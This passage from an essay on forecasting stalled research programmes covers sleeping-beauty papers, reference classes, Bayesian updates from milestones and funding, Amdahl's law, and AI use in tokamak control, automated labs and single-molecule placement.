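### Papers that scientists ignored for decades

Databases of scientific papers have an advantage over lists of technologies because they keep the papers that nobody found useful. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then start citing it heavily.

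Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how strongly 22 million papers fit this pattern. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year in between, they took the gap between the line and the actual citations and divided it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. They added up the results to get the paper's "beauty coefficient". A paper with no citations until it gets 100 in its fiftieth year scores 2,450, while one that does the same in its tenth year scores 450.

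The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on adsorption whose citations took off in 2002. Citations of a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide took off in 2007, three years after physicists reported isolating graphene, which chemists can make from graphite oxide. Among the 1,000 highest scorers, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so they concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

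That conclusion doesn't give a forecaster the probability that a neglected paper will wake. Ke and colleagues also left out the most neglected papers that never woke when they excluded 12.8 million papers with no citations, more than a third of the database.

van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, did count papers that stayed asleep. They looked at medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years. Of these, 5,247 then averaged at least five a year over the next five years, and about 4.28 million did not. The chance of waking in that period was therefore about one in 800.

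The chance of waking also fell as the sleep got longer. Of the papers published between 1998 and 2002, 1,568 woke after five years of sleep and 194 after ten, an eightfold drop. For papers from the early 1980s the drop was fourfold, so the rate of decline varies between periods. An earlier study by van Raan, summarised in his *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), found that the length of the sleep matters less when a paper still receives a few citations. The same may be true of research programmes, since a small group can preserve skills and equipment while a programme is stalled.

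But citations measure attention, not whether a technology works. Scientists and inventors do not even neglect the same papers. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated each paper's beauty coefficient twice, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The one-in-800 figure should therefore not be used as the base rate for stalled technologies. It mainly shows how rare revivals can be in a record that includes the failures, even when famous examples are easy to find.

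### Dismissals that people remember because they were wrong

Stories of experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived can also mislead forecasters in the other direction. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of it and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and three years later he ran the first reactor.

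The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used such cases to argue that experts may not see a major technology coming, even when it is very close. Michael Aird, another researcher, replied that the cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Rutherford may have deliberately played down the prospect, and his remark helped prompt the discovery that proved it wrong. Wright was speaking privately, and his remark may not have been a considered forecast. When a colleague asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten per cent. Events with a ten per cent probability should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the evidence well.

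Aird's broader objection was that a few cases cannot represent all the technology forecasts experts have made, especially when people chose those cases for being striking. For example, suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposed technologies and 20 arrive anyway. If people remember ten of those 20 mistakes and only five of the 980 correct dismissals, the experts will seem to have been wrong two-thirds of the time rather than 2%.

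His critics had some good replies. One argued that if a dismissal can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky had said. Another argued that Fermi's 10% still shows how little the leading expert could know a few years beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that selected cases are informative if they come from a short list. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are among the 100 most important inventions, at least 2% of important inventions surprised nearly everyone.

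Aird had claimed only that the evidence was less clear than it seemed, and most of these replies are compatible with that. The stories show that a technology can succeed after an expert dismisses it, but not how often this happens. To find that out, someone would have to collect dismissals from a particular period without knowing the outcomes, and then check them all. Kahn and Wiener's list is the nearest equivalent for optimistic forecasts, and more than half of the forecasts on it failed. But experts can also be too cautious, as they were in most of the recent AI forecasts that Todd scored.

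### One programme, several reference classes

Even with a complete record of failures, a forecaster has to decide which of them count as similar. The records above give very different rates:

| Reference class | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working technologies that stopped improving | Progress resumed | About 50% within 20 years |
| Innovations that futurists considered very likely in 1967 | In use by 2000 | 45% within 33 years |
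| Technologies in Gartner's trough | Recovered | About 40%, with no time limit |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Someone resolved them | 11% within 20 years |
| Medical papers with few citations | Widely cited | 0.1% within the next five years |

Molecular manufacturing in 2015 could have fitted several of these classes. The public had been excited about it and then lost interest, as with technologies in Gartner's trough. It was also a neglected body of theory, like the medical papers. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between classes the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrow classes of research programmes contain very few cases.

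Davidson's forecast shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. His favourite class alone allowed first-trial probabilities from 1/3000 to 1/50, which give a 0.5% and a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 when trials are measured in calendar years. Mathematical conjectures suggested 1/170, or about 6%. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Only the last of these has succeeded. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of his method, notes that the choice of classes greatly affects the result.

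Sceptics object that a base rate can reflect the forecaster's opinion. An enthusiast for a stalled technology will compare it with neural networks, and an opponent will compare it with cold fusion. Each can defend the comparison, and the resulting number looks more objective than the judgement behind it. This is a serious objection to any forecast that relies on a single reference class without justifying the choice. Forecasters can reduce the problem in several ways.

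**Using several classes with stated weights.** Davidson derived a limit or an estimate from each of four classes and said how informative he thought each one was, so readers who disagree can change a weight and see the effect. He combined the classes by judgement, not by a precise formula. A formula would also require a choice, because the answer depends on the type of average. For example, the ordinary average of 1/50, 1/300 and 1/3000 is about 1/127, because the highest value dominates, while their geometric mean is about 1/356. The weights should also change as failures accumulate. If each of these values starts with a third of the weight, then after 64 failed years 1/50 has 19% of the weight and 1/3000 has 44%.

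If forecasters choose a reference class after seeing how a programme has gone, they may count its failures twice. Davidson admits that knowing AGI had not arrived by 2020 may have influenced his choice of a low first-trial probability. His model then lowered the forecast again for the same years of failure. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down the rule for including cases before looking up their outcomes. The rule should set, for example, a minimum budget or number of researchers, so that nobody can dismiss an awkward failure as too small to count. This works best when the cases come from an old list, such as a funding agency's grants for a particular year, because the list will include programmes that people have since forgotten.

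**Grouping cases by the cause of the stall.** Past programmes that lacked an enabling technology are probably a better guide to a programme that lacks one now than a mix of all failed programmes. AI Impacts suggests several causes for its plateaus, including physical limits, a basic design that engineers had already perfected, wartime changes in research priorities, and falling fuel prices, which may have reduced the incentive to build more efficient tractors. A forecaster could group the plateaus by cause and compare how many in each group ended.

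Grouping by cause is the most promising of these remedies because it uses knowledge of how each programme works, but it is also the easiest to misuse. People often decide why a programme stalled only after they know how it ended. They conclude that the programmes that recovered had lacked a component and that the rest were unworkable. The recovery rate is then close to 100% in the first group and zero in the second because of how they sorted the cases. Many experts in 1970 would have put neural networks in the unworkable group. To avoid sorting by outcome, a forecaster has to assign the cause from documents written during the stall, such as reviews and funding decisions, and ideally have someone who doesn't know the outcome sort the cases.

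Dividing the cases by cause also leaves few in each group. If two of three similar programmes recovered, the usual 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from about 10% to 99%. A forecaster with so few cases should start from the recovery rate in a broader class and adjust it only slightly towards the rate in the narrow one.

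## When renewed work should change a forecast

Past cases give a forecaster a starting estimate for a stalled programme. When work resumes, how far to move that estimate depends on what restarted the work. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Cause of the stall | What changed | Kind of revival | Strongest new result | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | No training rule, too little data and computing power | Backpropagation, then graphics chips and the internet | Results, then money | AI proofs of famous conjectures, 2026 | Matching top experts at virtually all tasks |
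| Tokamak | The next machine was too large and expensive | Superconducting tape | A new component, then money | A 20-tesla magnet, 2021 | Breakeven, then a power plant |
| Dropped fusion designs | Sponsors chose the tokamak | Better computers and magnets, private investors | Mostly money, but results for the stellarator | Wendelstein 7-X's temperatures, 2017 | Triple products 13 to 3,400 times below the tokamak's record |
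| Cold fusion | Most laboratories could not reproduce the heat | Sponsors wanted to settle the question | Money and people | Unexpected fusion rates in slow deuterium beams, 2026 | Any repeatable sign of the claimed heat |
| Molecular manufacturing | Experimenters could not control the microscope tip, and public money was scarce | A company's money and a new kind of microscopy | Money, then results | Carbon pairs placed in 93% of trials, 2026 | Solid structures, moving parts, machines that build machines |
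| Old mathematical problems | Obscurity, or a missing idea | AI systems | Results | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | None for a proved theorem, but many problems remain open |

Some of the missing components, such as graphics chips and superconducting tape, came from industries that served other customers. A forecaster who read only a programme's own journals could easily have missed them.

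New components and methods also took decades to become useful. AlexNet won its competition 26 years after backpropagation became widely known, and the fusion magnet passed its test 35 years after the discovery of the first high-temperature superconductors. Discovering a component is therefore a reason to raise the long-term forecast, but forecasters should not raise the near-term forecast until the programme can buy enough of the component at an affordable price.

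Ranking these revivals by budget would have done little to help a forecaster predict which ones would work, because funding came before results in some cases and after them in others. AlexNet came before the large investments in neural networks, while Canadian Bank Note's project ran for years before its researchers published a result. Cold fusion has received funding, but its claimed excess heat is still unconfirmed.

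### What a milestone does to the estimate

An earlier example described a programme with 20 funded years, 40 idle ones and a 66% chance that its goal was feasible. Suppose its researchers now attempt a milestone. They have a 50% chance of reaching it if the goal is feasible and a 10% chance if it is not. If they succeed, the probability that the goal is feasible becomes

(0.66 × 0.5) / (0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.1) = 0.33/0.364 = 91%.

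If they fail, it drops to 0.33/0.636, or 52%. A forecaster who plans to raise the estimate after a success has to be willing to lower it after a failure.

The likelihood ratio of 5 depends on which goal the forecaster has in mind. For example, accurate placement of carbon atoms is much weaker evidence for a nanofactory than for electronic devices. If the chance of achieving that placement is 50% in a world where nanofactories can work and 40% in one where they cannot, the ratio is only 1.25, and a forecast of 66% rises to 71%.

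Feasibility is also a separate question from timing. Raising feasibility from 66% to 91% lifts the example programme's chance of success in its next funded year only from 1.7% to 2.3%. That chance should rise further if the milestone removed a step that the forecaster had expected to take a long time.

### What new money does

Suppose instead that a sponsor triples the programme's budget, and would have been just as likely to do so if the goal were impossible. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that the goal is feasible stays at 66%. But if tripling the money triples the work, each calendar year now counts as three trials, where one trial is a year of work at the old budget.

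If the goal is feasible, the chance that the next *k* trials all fail is 39/(39 + *k*) in Davidson's model, so the programme has even odds of succeeding within 39 trials. Running that many trials takes 39 years at the old budget and 13 at the new one. The new budget raises the overall chance of success within ten years from 13% to 29%.

Extra money also makes failure stronger evidence that the goal is infeasible. After ten more years without success, the probability that it is feasible would be 61% at the old budget and 52% at the tripled budget.

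Tripling a budget rarely triples the useful work, because new staff need training, groups repeat each other's experiments and everyone may have to wait for the same machine. Funding can also be some evidence of feasibility if the investors have seen unpublished data. If they would back 30% of feasible programmes and 20% of impossible ones, their decision to invest raises a 66% probability of feasibility to 74%.

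Forecasters have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Anyone who had already raised their estimate of SPARC's feasibility because of its magnet test should not have raised it again when investors responded to that test, although the investors' money was a good reason to expect the machine sooner.

### Announcements chosen for publicity

The jump to 91% is correct only if the researchers attempted one milestone and would have reported a failure. A company looking for investors may run many tests and announce whichever one succeeds. The table shows how much a single announced success should change the forecast if each test has a 50% chance of success when the goal is feasible and 10% when it is not.

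| Tests tried | At least one success, if feasible | At least one success, if not | Likelihood ratio | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 91% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3.2 | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 | 75% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 96% | 1.04 | 67% |

After thirty tests, the company would almost certainly have had something to announce either way, so the announcement means very little.

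A complete record could change the estimate far more. If the forecaster learned that exactly one of the ten tests succeeded, the probability of feasibility would drop to about 5%, because a feasible programme should have had around five successes. The same success can therefore justify an estimate of 91%, 75% or 5%, depending on what else the company tried and disclosed. The differences are smaller if the tests tend to succeed or fail together, as tests of one machine often do.

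Nuclear Engineering International reports that an independent panel, working under a Department of Energy programme, validated the performance tests of SPARC's magnet. This outside check makes a measurement error less likely, but a panel that examines only successful tests cannot correct for selection. Forecasters get better evidence when a company names a milestone and a date in advance.

Some announcements contain no results. In November 2026 Darío Gil, the US under secretary for science, said that a computing revolution would transform science and engineering (DiCristofaro, 2026, *we are in the middle of a computing revolution*). An official promoting a national AI programme would probably say this whether or not the programme was going to work. How researchers spend their time is better evidence.

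### How much faster thinking can help

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of a programme's time, including analysis, design and writing software. Building equipment, running experiments and waiting for permits take the rest. If AI does the thinking *S* times as fast, a job that used to take one year takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*S* years, so the whole programme speeds up by

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*).

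Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When *f* is 30%, even instant thinking makes the programme only 1.4 times as fast. For the example programme at its old budget, this speed-up would raise the chance of success within ten years from 13% to 17%. A ninefold speed-up would raise it to 46%.

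Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the law to several fields. He guessed that AI could address about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would make progress up to ten times as fast. He guessed 30% for commercial aviation, because manufacturers have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. He thought some of the same limits might apply to fusion, but was less sure.

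His figure for mathematics now looks low, at least for proving theorems. The prominent problems solved in OpenAI's October release would have taken mathematicians more than thirty years at their earlier rate. If the company did this work in under a year, the speed-up was more than thirtyfold, which is possible only if *f* is above about 97%. The comparison is rough, because the earlier rate came from a different list of conjectures and the company could run many copies of its model at once.

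In plasma physics, *f* depends on whether the machine exists. For an unfinished machine such as ITER, most of the time goes into negotiation, manufacturing and repairs. Even a generous guess of 10–20% for *f* gives a speed-up of at most 1.25. On a working tokamak, researchers plan each pulse and study the measurements afterwards, so *f* could plausibly be around half.

Atomic-scale fabrication is probably somewhere in between. Chemists can design and simulate a new tool molecule on a computer, but then somebody has to make it, put it in a cold vacuum chamber and test it one operation at a time. If design takes a third of the time, using AI to speed up design alone could make the programme at most 50% faster.

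These shares are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured them for any of the stalled programmes. Recent experiments give some idea of what AI can already do in physical research.

### AI in plasma control

Tokamak operators have to plan how the plasma's current, density and shape will change during a pulse. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes this planning as mostly trial and error. An engineer proposes a plan, retunes the control software, simulates the pulse and finds out why it failed.

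A single neural network replaced the retuning. It takes the engineer's targets as input and adjusts the coil currents and gas supply every millisecond. It was trained on a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Each simulated pulse began with a small plasma touching the inner wall. The network had to enlarge the plasma and pull it off the wall into a shape whose magnetic field leads the exhaust away.

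The researchers tested the network on 1,024 combinations of targets. It formed the required shape in 86% of them and held it until the end of the 1.2-second pulse in 58%. For the highest target currents, only 28% lasted to the end, and the researchers believe that many of the failed targets were out of the machine's reach without extra heating. At four pulses an hour, the same tests on a real tokamak would take 256 hours. But all the results come from a simulator, so the network hasn't been tested on anything the simulator leaves out.

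Other controllers have run on real machines. In *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues report testing one on DIII-D, an American tokamak. The controller computes commands directly from magnetic sensor readings, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape.

Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) describes a larger system called PACMAN, which the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University also tested on DIII-D. It runs several AI models together and measures, predicts and adjusts in a cycle of about 20 milliseconds. In one experiment, a model predicted a tearing mode, an instability that damages the plasma's confinement, about 200 milliseconds ahead, enough time for roughly ten cycles. A conventional controller detects the instability only after it has begun.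 PACMAN also took full control of the machine's six gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves.

These controllers react faster than any human could, so they may let a machine run closer to its limits without losing the plasma. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes plans for AI to guide SPARC's control system. This should slightly raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that SPARC will perform well once it runs. AI control hardly affects when SPARC will be finished, and none of these tests has broken the tokamak record for the triple product.

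### Automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that chooses the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the software selects an experiment based on what it has learned so far and turns it into instructions for the robots. The robots run the experiment, and the software analyses the data, updates its model and chooses again. Engineers have built such laboratories for drug discovery, chemical synthesis and new materials, among other uses.

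In a recent example, OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply, using molecular machinery taken out of cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram fell 40% compared with the best earlier method, and the amount of protein per litre rose 27%. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments, and the cost of a standard test protein fell to $422 per gram, according to R&D World.

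ManufacturingTomorrow reports that the work took six rounds over six months, or about a month per round. If GPT-5 spent a day thinking in each round, a model 100 times as fast would have saved less than six days out of six months. The laboratory gained more from running about 6,000 experiments in each round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and the length of these rounds supports that.

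Mass testing is practical for small, cheap samples, but not for machines as large and expensive as the tokamaks used in fusion research. Cold fusion researchers could test thousands of metal powders with matching controls, instead of the 420 tests that Google's team ran. If the calorimeters were reliable, such a search would give better evidence about whether any of the powders produce heat.

Automation can also fail in mundane ways. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that now run experiments around the clock, on subjects ranging from batteries to cancer therapies. Its title suggests that graduate students deal with the breakdowns.

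### Moving single molecules at Oak Ridge

The closest experiment to molecular manufacturing comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used AI to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope at 9.7 kelvin (about −263 °C).

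An image-recognition program finds the molecules, and another program assigns each one a target position. A neural network then sets the voltage, current and speed for dragging each molecule. The researchers first trained the network on moves with mostly random settings, then let it keep learning on the microscope. After each move, it received a small reward for bringing the molecule closer to the target and a large one for reaching it.

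The system built a regular pattern of 37 molecules, and measurements showed that electrons in the copper beneath it behaved much as they do in graphene. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a reprinted Department of Energy release, reports that this took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 24 moves per molecule. At roughly a minute each, the moves took about 15 hours, so faster thinking could have saved very little time.

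The same release first says that the AI worked for more than 25 hours "without a human operator", but later says that an operator sometimes had to repair the needle. Narasimha and colleagues call their method semi-automated. When molecules began moving the wrong way, a person reconditioned the needle and restarted the program. The team also had to retrain the network after fitting a new needle.

Moriarty's work on diamond stopped partly because of an unreliable needle, and AI did not solve that problem in the Oak Ridge experiment. Canadian Bank Note's researchers got further by redesigning the microscope. The Oak Ridge system also only slides molecules around and does not bond them into a new structure. In one test, a move counted as successful if the molecule landed within 0.3 nanometres of its target, three times the error Drexler allowed. The experiment is only weak evidence that nanofactories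 are any closer, though it is good evidence that AI can take over tedious work at this scale.

### A century of progress in a decade?

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. If current trends continued until AI matched that effort, AI research effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Even with much slower growth, their model gives more than a century of progress within ten years.

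They accept that experiments and equipment will hold research back, so they require ten times as much AI effort as their basic model does. They also give reasons why these limits may be looser than they seem. Researchers could replace some experiments with simulations and get more out of old data. With almost unlimited thinking available, they could plan each remaining experiment extremely carefully. Society could also move people and money into building laboratories, and later use robots to run them.

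Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn and be put to use. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered its games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but they took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the existing ones drove well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect "hard limits" wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing and economic policy.

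That argument is strongest for medicine and social policy, and weaker for most of the stalled programmes. Nobody gets hurt when a microscope misplaces a carbon atom or a plasma hits the chamber wall. Safety rules will matter more once companies want to build fusion plants near cities. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra separates two parts of the argument: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Fusion and nanotechnology developers also have to wait for such data.

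MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about technology in general even if fusion barely speeds up. They are forecasting average progress, so very fast progress in software and mathematics could make up for slow progress elsewhere. Forecasting a single programme requires the value of *f* for that programme. If physical work took as long as before, even instant thinking could make the programme ten times as fast only if *f* was at least 90%.

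AI may also make revivals harder to recognise. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan question the common assumption that AI will speed up research. Whether or not it does, it has made papers much easier to write. A sudden rise in publications on a dormant subject is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that researchers have returned to it, since a few people using chatbots may have produced the increase.

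### When the cause of the stall decides

In *The slow road to digital matter*, Richard Jones suggests that AI's usefulness to a stalled programme depends on why it stalled. Some AI enthusiasts expect artificial general intelligence to develop molecular nanotechnology quickly. He finds that plausible if politics was the only obstacle, but if Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology, Jones thinks it is "not clear that AI will help".

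Faster work on an unworkable design only produces failures sooner, but those failures would still be useful if they persuaded researchers to try something else. An AI system with an accurate model of the physics might also show that Drexler's stiff gears were a mistake and design soft machines that work more like cells. The goal would then be feasible by another route, as machine translation was after researchers gave up on hand-written rules.

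AI has already found unfamiliar approaches in mathematics, such as the strange new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In a much smaller example from fusion, the network that Adishchev and colleagues trained stretched the plasma much faster than the targets required just before pulling it off the wall. Nearly every version they trained did this, and they suspect that it makes the transition smoother. However, a new way to shape a plasma is far from a new kind of reactor, and a new approach in physical research still has to pass its own experiments.

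AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and Kuo, 2025) reviewed studies that compared self-driving laboratories with other ways of choosing experiments. The median self-driving laboratory reached the same goal with a sixth as many experiments, and the reduction tended to be larger when the experiments involved more variables.

This can matter much more than faster thinking. In a programme where *f* is 30%, suppose that experiments take up all the remaining 70% and AI cuts their number to a sixth. With thinking 100 times as fast, the speed-up is

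1/(0.30/100 + 0.70/6) = 8.4,

instead of 1.4. If half of the remaining time goes into construction that AI cannot shorten, the speed-up is only 2.4. The sixfold saving may also be too optimistic for a stalled programme. It comes from searches in which researchers already knew which variables to adjust and could measure success. Cold fusion researchers have never had a reliable effect to improve, and Moriarty's group needed a usable microscope tip before it needed a better choice of experiments.

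Forecasters could replace some of this guesswork by looking at a laboratory's records. If its equipment often stands idle while people decide what to do next, AI will probably speed up the programme a good deal. If the researchers have many experiments planned and are waiting to use a machine, a second machine would help more than AI.
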